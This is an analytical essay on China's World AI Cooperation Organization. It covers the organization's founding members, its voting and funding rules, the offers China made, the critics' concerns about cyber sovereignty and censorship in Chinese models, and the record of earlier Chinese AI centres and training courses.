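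Xi offered no money. Indonesia's government expected membership to help with digital infrastructure, data centres and developing talent, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026). Of these, Xi plainly offered help only with talent. Guterres named three things that developing countries need: open models they can adapt, computing power they can afford and training for the people who will use them. Chinese companies already supply the models, and Xi promised some training, but he offered no computing power, which is the most expensive of the three.

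In 2025, Xu described a much bolder idea: a fund that would collect a modest royalty on commercial AI revenues and use it to address imbalances in development. Such a fund would move resources from countries that have AI to those that lack it. It does not appear in any official description of the agreement.

The offers did not include anything on safety either, though safety was one of the four main points of Xi's speech. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and later for measures to "forestall loss of control". The Action Plan had left out that frontier risk, so China's public account of the dangers had become somewhat fuller in a year.

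China made these offers, not WAICO. Xi promised the training to developing countries in general. The regional centres would serve groupings that include many states outside WAICO, such as India, which is in both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Singapore and Thailand, which are in ASEAN. A government could apparently accept everything on the list without signing the agreement. This is evidence that China sincerely wants wider access, but it weakens the claim that access requires a new organization.

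Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends another route, "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool computing resources and expertise to depend less on the two AI superpowers. It mentions Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. In his Shanghai speech, Guterres asked for support for a UN network of capacity-building centres and a future UN Global Fund for AI. More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centres to the network.

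Some supporters see these routes as complementary. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs an AI centre at Kenya's Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, told CGTN that he was "very happy" about WAICO. He said work could go faster because Fudan University, his own university and Kenya already belonged to the UN-supported network. Wafula, who was speaking for himself and not for the Kenyan government, reasonably treats WAICO as an addition to cooperation that had started without it.

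### A voice in the rules

Membership may matter more for influence than for access to technology. RRI's *Indonesia Joins WAICO as Founder to Shape Global AI Governance* (2026) quotes Airlangga as saying that founders "naturally have first access to all discussions on AI developments". An analysis by ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, also ranked the chance to shape international rules from the start above access to technology. Ministers and delegates from the founding states held their first high-level meeting on 18 July, two days after signing, according to RRI's *At WAICO Founding States, Indonesia* (2026).

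Tokayev made the strongest claim for WAICO. He called its creation a decision of "historic significance" and said he was confident that it could become the foundation of a universal system of AI governance, as Kazakhstan Today (2026) reported. Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and wanted it "at an early date".

Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, makes a more careful case in Asia Times (2026). He accepts that China is building influence through WAICO and that the organization has yet to deliver what it promised. But he argues that countries used to following rules written by others should accept an invitation to help write them, even an invitation "issued by Beijing and shaped by its interests". This seems right, because the agreement appears to demand little of members. A government that joins can regularly put its views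 to one of the two leading AI powers and ignore whatever it dislikes.

The same lack of obligation limits how much influence members gain from having a voice. A 2025 opinion article in China Daily predicted that a global AI body would set technical standards, certification and safety frameworks that American companies would need to follow. WAICO has no known power to bind its own members, let alone companies in countries that have not joined. Its standards would matter in those countries only if enough buyers demanded them. WAICO has also not published a voting rule, so it is impossible to know how much weight Lesotho's view would carry against China's.

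A separate objection, made in Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, is that attempts to consolidate international AI governance are premature, and that many decentralized efforts suit such a new and complex problem better. That argument would offer little to the 118 countries that were in none of the decentralized efforts the UN experts sampled, but it counts against Tokayev's hope for a universal system. WAICO would fit the Brookings view quite well if it were simply one more group among many.

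The journal Nature gave the proposal outside support in a 2025 editorial. In the extract that appears in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, its editors argued that creating WAICO was in every country's interest and that governments should "get on board". Their reasons differed from Li's. They worried that AI models do not fully understand the world and "can fail in unpredictable ways", and they saw WAICO as a body to coordinate AI regulation. They were writing before the agreement existed, and the organization that states later signed up to has no known regulatory role, so the editorial supports a stronger body than the one China has founded.

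### Open to every state, under the UN Charter

China has invited governments that were unlikely to accept. In November 2026 its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the South China Morning Post. China also invited the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. These invitations are consistent with the claim that any state may join, although China risked little by making them if it expected refusals. The G7 has made no comparable offer to China.

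The phrase "under the UN Charter" is imprecise. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent organization that "follows the purposes of the UN Charter", which is a promise about conduct. NATO's members make a similar promise in the opening lines of their treaty. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, places WAICO "outside the United Nations system".

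Guterres's presence blurred this distinction. At a meeting on 17 July, Wang Yi welcomed him as having come to "witness the signing ceremony", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Qazi thinks the Secretary-General's attendance gave WAICO a legitimacy that a purely Chinese programme would lack, and it probably did.

Guterres's words committed the UN to much less. In the UN's text of the speech, he did not urge any state to join WAICO. He mentioned it once, calling it the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, which he praised as a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership. He then said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built" through the UN's Global Dialogue, which had first met in Geneva that month.

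Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted only the line about a seat at the table, so a reader would naturally conclude that the table was WAICO.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), has a similar effect. It combines the remarks of Guterres, Tokayev and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand into one summary, in which the speakers hope and believe that WAICO will play an important role. Tokayev certainly said something similar. Guterres may have said so in private, but the UN's text of his speech does not include it. Thailand, whose prime minister is also included in the summary, is not among the 37 known signatories.

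Guterres did endorse most of the diagnosis. He agreed that AI capability is too concentrated and that developing countries need help, and he credited China with real contributions. He also asked for common approaches to testing and risk assessment, and for the protection of human rights, a subject Xi did not mention in his speech.

### The states that stayed out

Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations came to the conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Most of the states among them did not sign at the ceremony, though some may have needed more time.

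India is the most important absentee for an organization that claims to answer the call of the Global South. Its government does not seem to have given a public reason, so the explanations below are guesses, though plausible ones. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece by a fellow at a research centre in Kochi, suggests that India has security concerns and does not want to be seen joining an alternative to Western frameworks. India's World points to worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries.

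Before a summit in China in 2025, unnamed Indian officials told reporters that India could support dialogue on AI governance without joining the new body, according to Outlook Business. That was about a year before the signing, so India's reluctance probably had little to do with particular clauses of the agreement. On 20 February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the supply chains for AI and chips (ANI, *India formally joins Pax Silica Declaration*, 2026).

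India does take part in AI diplomacy. It hosted the New Delhi summit and, according to ANI's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead India delegation*, sent a minister to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Less than two weeks later, it sent a delegation to Shanghai led by a joint secretary, a senior civil servant. Indian companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money. So the largest country in the Global South gets some of the access that WAICO's supporters talk about, but seeks influence over AI governance in other forums.

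Singapore's digital minister told parliament on 9 September 2026 that the government had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its other dealings with China and other AI initiatives (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026). The decision would depend on WAICO's objectives, areas of common interest and how the organization would complement what Singapore already does. The minister also said that ASEAN had no common position. Seven of its members had signed by then.

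## The case that it spreads state control and Chinese influence

WAICO's critics expect it to slowly spread a Chinese idea of how governments should treat AI, through meetings, training courses and shared drafts, until the idea is familiar enough to be taken for everyone's view. They don't claim that it can force its members to do anything. They worry both that governments will gain more control over what their citizens can read and say, and what they can ask AI systems, and that China will gain more influence over governments. Either could happen without the other, since a country might censor AI systems with no help from Beijing, or buy Chinese software and keep a free press.

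### From Shanghai to the UN

In May 2026, two months before the signing, Basu predicted that China would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance and then use that consensus to coordinate positions at the UN. Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, made a similar argument after the signing in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. Caster thinks WAICO could extend China's influence without replacing any existing body, if members get used to China's approach and then promote it in more influential forums.

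Neither of them describes the process in detail, but it would presumably start with a meeting in Shanghai, where China or the Secretariat would circulate a draft, perhaps a statement that every country should regulate AI according to its own national conditions. The members would agree to it, since they would give up nothing by doing so and common approaches to governance are among the organization's aims. In New York or Geneva, their 38 delegations would then support the wording in the UN's Global Dialogue or co-sponsor a resolution that contains it. Other developing countries would receive a finished text that also includes promises of training and technology, and they would have little reason to fight over one sentence about sovereignty. The General Assembly would adopt the resolution without a vote. A government that censors AI could then cite a UN text in its defence, and China could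 present the rule as a global one.

The official summaries of the agreement leave out the Council's voting rule, but Russia's foreign ministry has published the full text. Anna Sytnik (2026), a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council, describes the rule in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote, so Lesotho's formally counts as much as China's. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. No member has a veto, and 26 of the 38 members could adopt a common position over the objections of the other 12.

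Sytnik also points out that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The Council must consider regional balance when it chooses a chair and forms the Secretariat, but the agreement sets no fixed rotation. WAICO collects annual contributions and, if the Council approves, may also accept voluntary money from states, companies and individuals. The agreement does not cap any donor's share or require a public register of gifts, so China could pay for most of the work and host all of it within the rules.

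The day after the signing, the Russian news site Gazeta.ru (2026) cited conference materials that described Russia and China as the organization's de facto leaders, jointly shaping approaches to global AI governance. The claim is flattering to Russia, and ministers from Brazil or Indonesia would probably not accept it.

The weak point in the mechanism is that members may not have to vote at the UN as they did in the Council. No public account of the agreement mentions such a duty, so a member could approve a text in the Council and abandon it at the UN a month later. Members would vote together only as long as they wanted the same thing, or wanted China's goodwill enough to go along.

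### What cyber sovereignty permits

Critics expect the bloc to spread cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet, data and now AI within its territory as it chooses, without interference from other states. Every government claims some of this authority; the European Union, for example, applies its AI Act to American companies that sell in Europe. Caster objects to the Chinese version because, as he describes it, international human rights law and the principles of internet freedom do not limit it in practice.

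Without those limits, the principle allows a government to block foreign websites, cut off the internet during a protest, make companies store data where the police can reach it, or require chatbots to give the official account of a war. If a foreign government complains, the government can accuse it of meddling in internal affairs.

Since 2023, China has required any generative model that companies offer to its public to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch, according to Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks. Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk are both fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. They also cite a benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests models on "sensitive politics", including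 territorial claims and history, as part of AI safety. A government that asks WAICO for help with "safe" AI might therefore get a definition of safety that includes protecting the ruling party.

In a position paper submitted to a UN body on digital security in the week of the signing, China called for respect for cyber sovereignty and for each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies. Caster reads the second demand as a way to make authoritarian technology respectable. The demand could also be meant literally, since a poor country that wants the cheapest model has good reason to resist pressure over where to buy it.

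Cyber sovereignty also affects who takes part in governance. Under a multilateral approach governments decide, while a multistakeholder approach also includes companies, engineers and civil society. Caster says that China prefers the more multilateral parts of the UN system. His own organization, ARTICLE 19, took the opposite position in a March consultation on the UN's Global Dialogue, asking it to ensure a multistakeholder approach and work towards AI frameworks that comply with human rights (ARTICLE 19, 2026). WAICO's Council can admit states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, so ARTICLE 19 has no obvious way to take part. The groups that document censorship are mostly outside government, and the subject would be easier to avoid without them.

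The founding agreement gives the critics only modest support. It commits WAICO to respect national sovereignty, but many treaties contain similar commitments, and the UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states. The agreement also includes the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That phrase comes from China's Belt and Road diplomacy, and Brazil and South Africa have now signed a treaty that contains it. The ministry's summary does not mention human rights, but no public description of the agreement says it endorses censorship, so the critics are predicting how governments will use a vague clause.

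### The voting record

UN votes should be a good test of the mechanism, but there are few of them. China's 2024 resolution passed by consensus, so no government had to record a position. The General Assembly did hold a recorded vote on 12 February 2026, five months before the signing, when it appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

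Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China. The vote is therefore evidence that Washington was isolated, but it provides almost no evidence of a Chinese bloc. Democracies also did much of the diplomatic work. Spain and Costa Rica guided the negotiations on the resolution that created the panel, and Estonia co-chairs the Global Dialogue with El Salvador.

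The appeal to sovereignty that day came from the American delegate, who objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and said that both the panel and the Dialogue exceeded the UN's mandate. Her complaint was about the UN's power over states rather than a state's power over its citizens. Still, a government that wants to keep international bodies away from its AI policy can now cite the United States as well as China.

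The speeches around the vote show that UN members already coordinate in blocs. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, and asked for frameworks that include them fairly. Cyprus spoke for 42 countries, the European Union's 27 members and 15 other states, which is more than WAICO has. If it is legitimate for the EU to agree on a position and bring in other states to support it, it is hard to object to WAICO doing the same, so any objection has to be to the content of its positions.

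China already had a much larger caucus in the Group of 77, but that group includes India and many other states that might water down a Chinese draft. WAICO probably gives China a more compliant starting point. It is smaller, deals only with AI and meets in China, so it could agree on a text first and then present it to the Group of 77. WAICO's 38 members are only a fifth of the General Assembly. But in February just 119 states voted for or against, and 38 votes would have been almost two-thirds of the 60 needed for a simple majority.

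Georgia may be the best early case to follow. In February it joined the EU's statement, which called on the panel's members to uphold its independence. On 31 July it signed the WAICO agreement. Four days later CEIAS published a comment by Caster calling Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe and urging the EU to watch who followed. Serbia had not joined the EU's statement in February, although several of its Balkan neighbours had. WAICO may therefore have attracted a Serbian government that already differed from the EU on this subject, whereas a change in Georgia's position would be new.

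Joint statements offer some evidence that Chinese wording spreads to other countries. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* records a text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic grouping, that calls for closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" based on respect for national sovereignty. In 2025, Chinese officials described WAICO's tasks using nearly the same three items. Nine of the SCO's ten members are also founding members of WAICO. The tenth, India, evidently accepts the wording but has refused to join WAICO.

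When China takes a text to the whole UN, though, it has to make concessions, as it did over the 2024 resolution. Basu notes that the resolution also links AI to national sovereignty, so China got something in return. A larger bloc behind China might help it get better terms next time, but WAICO was still in preparation in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the critics are right.

### What happened with the internet

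Basu bases much of his argument on China's earlier diplomacy about the internet. In the 1990s American diplomats promoted an open network with little regulation and a role for companies and civil society. China disliked this approach but had to accept it abroad. At home it built the Great Firewall, its system for censoring foreign websites. Few other governments copied this system at first.

Many governments now use similar controls. Iran and Russia shut down networks, block content and monitor users, and Basu writes that India and Indonesia, both democracies, do the same. Basu attributes the spread mainly to domestic politics, not to imitation of China. A government facing riots, for example, can decide to shut down the internet without Chinese training.

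He also finds that a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not won over the Global South, and he thinks developing countries are unlikely to fully accept the two governments' state-controlled vision. These countries buy Chinese AI products and attend Chinese training sessions, but many also see value in human rights safeguards. This is a serious concession from a critic, because it means the technology has spread without most of the ideology.

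Since the signing, Basu's judgement that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions is out of date, but his finding about norms holds up better. According to Sytnik, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. It seems to be joining groups on both sides, which is a sensible policy for a country between large powers but poor evidence of ideological commitment.

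Basu's history suggests a more modest and probably stronger criticism. If governments adopt information controls for their own reasons, China doesn't need to teach them anything. WAICO would only have to offer them technology, training and respectability without asking how they treat their citizens. Officials from Myanmar or Belarus, both founding members, could then attend international meetings on trustworthy AI where no one mentions censorship. Foreign pressure has never been very effective against such governments, and WAICO could weaken it further.

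### Influence that arrives with the equipment

Wong and Fedasiuk also wrote before the signing, and their article is about Chinese AI governance in general, not WAICO. They describe three channels through which Chinese rules reach other countries:

- Chinese bodies send large numbers of proposals to the organizations that set technical standards. In 2025 they filed 505 with the two main ones, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether this reflects real expertise or an effort to maximize volume.
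- China makes regional agreements. It announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and it agreed with ASEAN in 2025 to launch an AI safety network.
- Chinese companies sell equipment and advice together. Since 2017 they have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries.

They consider the last channel the most important. A ministry with Huawei equipment in its data centre and a Chinese consultant on site may copy Chinese regulations because that is easiest. Chinese models already comply with those regulations, so Chinese suppliers would then have an advantage in the next tender. American companies would have to build a separate version for that country, censor their products or leave the market.

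If this argument is right, influence could spread without any vote in the Council or the UN. In CEIAS's collection, Veronika Blablová similarly expects WAICO to serve China less by shaping principles directly than by giving it more partners, "a standing constituency for its UN positions" and new openings for Chinese AI. Norms might then spread through models and infrastructure instead of documents. WAICO's plan to match members with suppliers would fit this pattern.

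But the figure of 106 countries is also evidence that WAICO doesn't matter much. China built that business without an AI organization, in nearly three times as many countries as have joined WAICO. And if buying the equipment reliably moved countries toward China's politics, Basu should have found much more agreement with Beijing than he did. Wong and Fedasiuk give good reasons why a ministry might copy Chinese rules, but apart from the Laos and Cambodia announcements, they offer few examples of governments doing so.

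The United States also spreads its standards through its technology. According to India's World, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at the 2026 New Delhi summit that Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. Basu compares China's effort with the way the United States shaped the early internet to suit its own values and companies. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to use this method better. Their main concern is the sales of American companies, and a health minister in Zambia has no duty to share that concern.

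As the comparison shows, China isn't the only country that exports standards, but the standards may not be equally good. A buyer still has to consider how each supplier's rules affect the product, including whether they lead to censorship in AI models.

### Censorship inside the models

The clearest rule that Wong and Fedasiuk describe is a Chinese security standard called TC260-003. Developers must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and blacklist the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. That category includes political material that the Communist Party objects to. The standard also calls for suspending users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers from a model.

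Filtering at this stage affects open-weight models, which people often assume are free of control once downloaded. A company can remove a filter placed on top of a model, such as a list of banned words, but it can't so easily restore what the model never learned. Wong and Fedasiuk say that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, and repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. The political slant remains even after researchers remove the basic filters from copies running on their own machines.

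This is a problem for a school or newspaper that builds on such a model, though Wong and Fedasiuk do not say how often it occurs, in which languages, or how far it extends beyond subjects that are sensitive in China. Basu warns that a Chinese model could censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it, but he reports no test of this. If he is right, a student in Nairobi who asks about Kenyan protests would get a worse answer because of a rule written for Chinese politics.

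Users with the skill can train an open-weight model further on other material, as Alicia García Herrero of the investment bank Natixis notes in CEIAS's collection. An independent newspaper could use this to correct the model's account of 1989, but an authoritarian government could also use it to add its own forbidden topics. Many smaller users will use the model unchanged. The political content hardly matters for many technical uses, though the safety record of Chinese models is a separate problem.

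A country's exposure to this censorship doesn't depend on whether it belongs to WAICO. Indian companies already use Chinese models, and a founding member can buy American ones. WAICO could increase its members' exposure by promoting Chinese models, or reduce it if members used the organization to demand tests for political bias before adopting a model. The agreement allows for a working group on such tests, but China would have little reason to welcome one.

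### Whether the democracies could stop it

WAICO is hard to describe as simply a league of autocracies. Its supporters can point out that its founding members include Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya, which all hold competitive elections. These countries also have courts, newspapers and opposition parties that would notice if their governments endorsed censorship through WAICO. Brazil's minister for public-sector management and innovation, Esther Dweck, was among the representatives at the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

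It is less certain that the democracies could block a text. If all 38 founding members take their seats and vote, stopping a two-thirds majority takes 13 votes. By a rough count, the democracies have nine: Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal, Zambia, Lesotho, Malaysia and Dominica. Adding Serbia and Georgia, where the opposition disputes recent elections, would bring the total to 11. The democracies would therefore need votes from a few other members. They might well get them on a question that divided the organization, since governments such as Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's have their own reasons not to want China to dominate it.

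Only states that complete ratification will have a full vote, however, and the first two to act were China and Russia. Democracies often need a parliamentary debate before they can ratify a treaty, so they may join late. If the agreement takes effect with only a few members, they could choose the first head of the Secretariat, create the first working groups and adopt the first common positions before Brazil has a vote.

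## The case for judging it by what it delivers

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suspects that the arguments about votes and drafts start in the wrong place by assuming that WAICO's documents will matter. She writes that most people seem to treat WAICO as a body for setting norms, although rules and standards are only one part of what China says it is for. In her view, governments are attracted mainly by the chance to obtain AI capabilities. If she is right, WAICO should be judged much as an aid agency would be, by what its members receive and whether it is useful to them.

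### Old programmes under a new name

Blablová says that, on present evidence, WAICO looks mostly like an "institutionalized container" for AI work that China was already doing with individual countries. She adds that its vagueness is typical of the initiatives Beijing has announced in recent years.

China's activity before the signing supports her. Eleven weeks before the ceremony, Liu (2026) described Chinese AI projects abroad in *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*, an opinion piece for the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily. Farmers in Mozambique were planting rice with Chinese drones, robots in Uzbekistan were cleaning solar panels, and a Chinese company had opened a translation centre with a partner in Malaysia. Liu also cited projects in Russia, Tajikistan and Pakistan. All six countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July.

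Liu probably chose countries on good terms with China, and Chinese companies also have technology projects in many states that did not sign. So the match doesn't prove that the projects led to the signatures, but it does show that these six governments were already working with China on AI without WAICO.

Much of WAICO's programme existed elsewhere. In a Fudan University report, *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, Jiang (2026) writes that a China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai launched a platform in January 2025 to match companies with partners, transfer technology and train people. Matching and training are also two of WAICO's main tasks.

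An organization that only gives its members a place to meet can still be useful. A ministry that negotiates alone with a Chinese supplier doesn't know what its neighbours paid or whether the product worked for them. If Kenya, Zambia and Lesotho met regularly in Shanghai, they could compare terms and perhaps bargain together. That would help the members, though China might not welcome it.

China could also use WAICO for plans that stall in other groups. In September 2026, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS. The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* found neither in the declaration from the leaders' New Delhi summit, which promised only broader cooperation on access to AI. India is building its own models with public money and has little reason to want a Chinese-led platform. But it isn't a member of WAICO, so the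 proposal would face one fewer obstacle there. China could also try again in BRICS when it takes over the chair in 2027.

Some members want WAICO to be more than a channel for Chinese aid. At the November meeting in Beijing, Iran's Emadoddin Fatemizadeh suggested that members pool their resources, according to Tehran Times. He said China has the stronger technology, and Iran could contribute specialists and places to apply it. An exchange among 38 countries would be hard to arrange through bilateral deals, so it would be one of the clearer signs that WAICO had added something beyond them.

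### Influence without authority

*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an October 2026 essay in Singapore's Business Times, argues that WAICO "does not need authority" to shape how the world uses AI. It warns Western readers against dismissing the organization as theatre.

The claim is plausible. Suppose a transport ministry official spends three weeks in Shanghai, sees a Chinese traffic system at work and meets the engineers who built it. A year later her ministry needs a traffic system. She can buy any product, but she already knows one supplier and may write the tender around the features she saw. The visit could therefore influence the purchase without any formal vote. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 makes a similar point in the CEIAS collection, where he lists training officials and building lasting networks among the ways institutions gradually shape what people accept as best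 practice.

This sort of influence depends on good products, and a tour of Shanghai would do China little good if its AI models were poor. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects China's wish to set rules for AI with the strength of its newest models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The claim is hard to disprove because almost any Chinese sale to a member could count as evidence of WAICO's influence, even one that would have happened anyway. A fair test must compare what members get through WAICO with what they were already getting. WAICO has barely begun work, so the best available evidence comes from the centres and courses China set up before it.

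### What the China-BRICS centre has produced

Jiang says China launched the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center in July 2024. The center's Shanghai base opened on 3 January 2025 at a city conference held to support AI companies and promote global cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils initiatives to bolster artificial intelligence* (2025).

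Its first known products came out in July 2025, at the same conference where Li Qiang proposed WAICO. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) describes a committee of companies, a guide for AI companies that want to expand abroad, and an AI agent called Navigator that advises on foreign markets. Navigator was meant to draw on a database of AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions.

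These tools are sensible for an exporter, such as a Chinese start-up working out how to enter the Brazilian market. Wei Kai, of the state research academy that presented them, said the database should become a reliable assistant for "BRICS enterprises pursuing global expansion". In principle an Ethiopian company could use it too, but few companies in the poorer BRICS countries have AI products to export, so most of the benefit presumably goes to Chinese firms. The tools would be of very little use to a health ministry looking for help with X-rays.

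Two months later the centre presented further progress at a BRICS industry forum in Xiamen. Zhu (2025) mentions these "recent advances" in *BRICS Forum in Xiamen Seals 14 Industry Deals* but doesn't name any. The 14 industrial projects signed at the forum are more tangible, but Zhu doesn't attribute any to the centre.

In July 2026, students from a BRICS summer school toured the building. They tried a MiniMax video generator, Tencent's palm-payment system, smart glasses and a robotic exoskeleton, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University. All came from Chinese companies. After two years, the centre's public record consists mostly of help for exporters and a showroom. It may also have arranged deals or technology transfers in private, but it would normally want people to know about them.

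WAICO could easily become a larger version of the showroom. To avoid that, its planned service for matching supply with demand would need to start with what a buyer wants and look for suppliers in several countries.

### The Laos centre and the Lao language model

Laos is a more encouraging case because the need there is obvious and China has tried to meet it. On 23 February 2025, the nearby Chinese region of Guangxi agreed with the Lao government to set up an AI centre. It was China's first AI cooperation platform with an ASEAN country, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Laos Build AI Innovation Cooperation Center*. The stated aim was to build Laos's basic AI capabilities.

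The centre opened in September 2025, according to Internet Laos' *Laos Is Building an AI Strategy* (2026), an online guide that collects official announcements and press reports. The following month, a Lao technology company and a China-Laos communication centre announced a national language model for Lao. Reports from that autumn include translation between Lao, Chinese and English among its uses. A Lao-language tool called LaoAI is also in early use in the government's messaging system, though Internet Laos doesn't make clear how much of it came from the cooperation with China.

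Seven months from agreement to opening is quick. And companies tend to neglect products like a model for Lao, because Laos has fewer than eight million people and little money to spend on software.

The model's quality can be tested with *LaoBench* (2026), a set of test questions for language models in Lao. *LaoBench* combines questions written by experts with questions that AI agents helped to verify, and keeps some private so that developers cannot train on the answers. When open and closed models were tested on it, even the strong multilingual ones did worse than human experts, especially at translating faithfully and reasoning about Lao culture. If the Lao national model does better on the private questions than a general model that anyone can download for free, the Chinese cooperation has delivered something valuable; otherwise, the ministry could have used the free model.

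Laos is also a good place to test Blablová's other argument, that Chinese norms could spread through models and infrastructure, helped by low prices, because few countries depend more on Chinese equipment. According to CGTN (2026), China has supported Laos's nationwide 5G network, and Laos uses Chinese satellites to survey land and prevent disasters.

Yet the Lao government has sought much of its advice on AI governance elsewhere. Internet Laos describes a governance framework that Laos developed with support from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The clearest public outline of the country's draft AI strategy came from a meeting in Vientiane between Lao officials and AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme. The cabinet approved the draft only in principle in September 2026 and the full text isn't public, so it may still contain a good deal of Chinese material. But even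 in Laos, where Blablová's mechanism should work best, the government seems to be taking advice from several countries and organisations besides China, which supplies its equipment.

Larger members also have more choice of equipment. Jiang reports that Indonesia is building local AI cloud services with both Microsoft and Alibaba, so if standards come with infrastructure, Indonesia will receive two sets.

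Blablová's argument is probably stronger for infrastructure than for models. Replacing a national 5G network takes years and a lot of money, while a developer can sometimes replace one language model with another in an afternoon, at least in a simple application. A ministry that also relies on a Chinese company for computing power, maintenance and staff training would find it much harder to switch.

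None of this required WAICO. The Laos centre was running about ten months before the signing. Vientiane Times' *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body* presented membership as a step towards the country's digital transformation, but the Lao government had already taken most of the practical steps.

### Courses for twenty or thirty people

China offered 5,000 training places when WAICO was founded, and its earlier courses give some idea of what a place is likely to mean:

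- In September 2024, officials from BRICS countries spent 20 days studying AI technology and governance in three Chinese cities, as Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024) reported. One of them was a deputy director from South Africa's communications department.
- A scholarship programme called Golden Egret brought 30 people from 22 countries to a 30-day course in August and September 2025, according to Sina Fujian's *2026金砖国家新工业“金鹭”卓越奖学金项目启动报名* (2026). They were middle-ranking and senior officials, industry staff and academics.
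- In April 2026, 21 people from 12 developing countries spent two weeks in Shanghai on a course organized by China's internet registry, as CGAIG (2026) recorded.

Offering 1,000 places a year would take 33 to 50 courses of 20 to 30 people each. China could manage that, and it would be a large increase on what it seems to have offered so far. But courses of two to four weeks, while long enough to teach an official what to ask a supplier, are too short to teach them how to build or test a model.

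China also offers deeper training on a smaller scale. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a Thai graduate who had never worked with AI before he spent three years at Guizhou University. He now develops AI products for a Thai telecommunications company. The report also describes 20 Vietnamese students who took a four-month course in Chinese and AI-related subjects at Shandong University and then joined the Vietnamese branch of Goertek, a Chinese hardware maker. All of these students trained in China without WAICO's help.

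The number of places is therefore a poor measure of success. A better one would be how many trainees still work on AI in their own countries two years later, and whether they work for their government, a local company or a Chinese employer. Chinese sources tend to report how many people attended and quote satisfied students.

Reports on projects have the same weakness. Liu writes that drones and satellite navigation covered more than 5,300 hectares of farmland in Mozambique and that rice yields there rose from about 150 kilograms per mu (2.3 tonnes per hectare) to over 400 (6 tonnes per hectare). An increase that large would matter a great deal to the farmers. But Liu doesn't separate the effect of the drones from that of seed, fertilizer, irrigation or better advice, so the increase doesn't show that AI raised yields.

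The number of centres is also growing. On 24 May 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, attended the inauguration in Beijing of an AI industry centre for China and ASEAN, and in *Opening Remarks* (2026) he thanked the Chinese industry ministry for arranging it. SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing* describes it as part of an existing series of meetings between digital ministers. Photographs in Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) show journalists touring another China-ASEAN centre in October, in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, and one visitor playing a board game against a robot.

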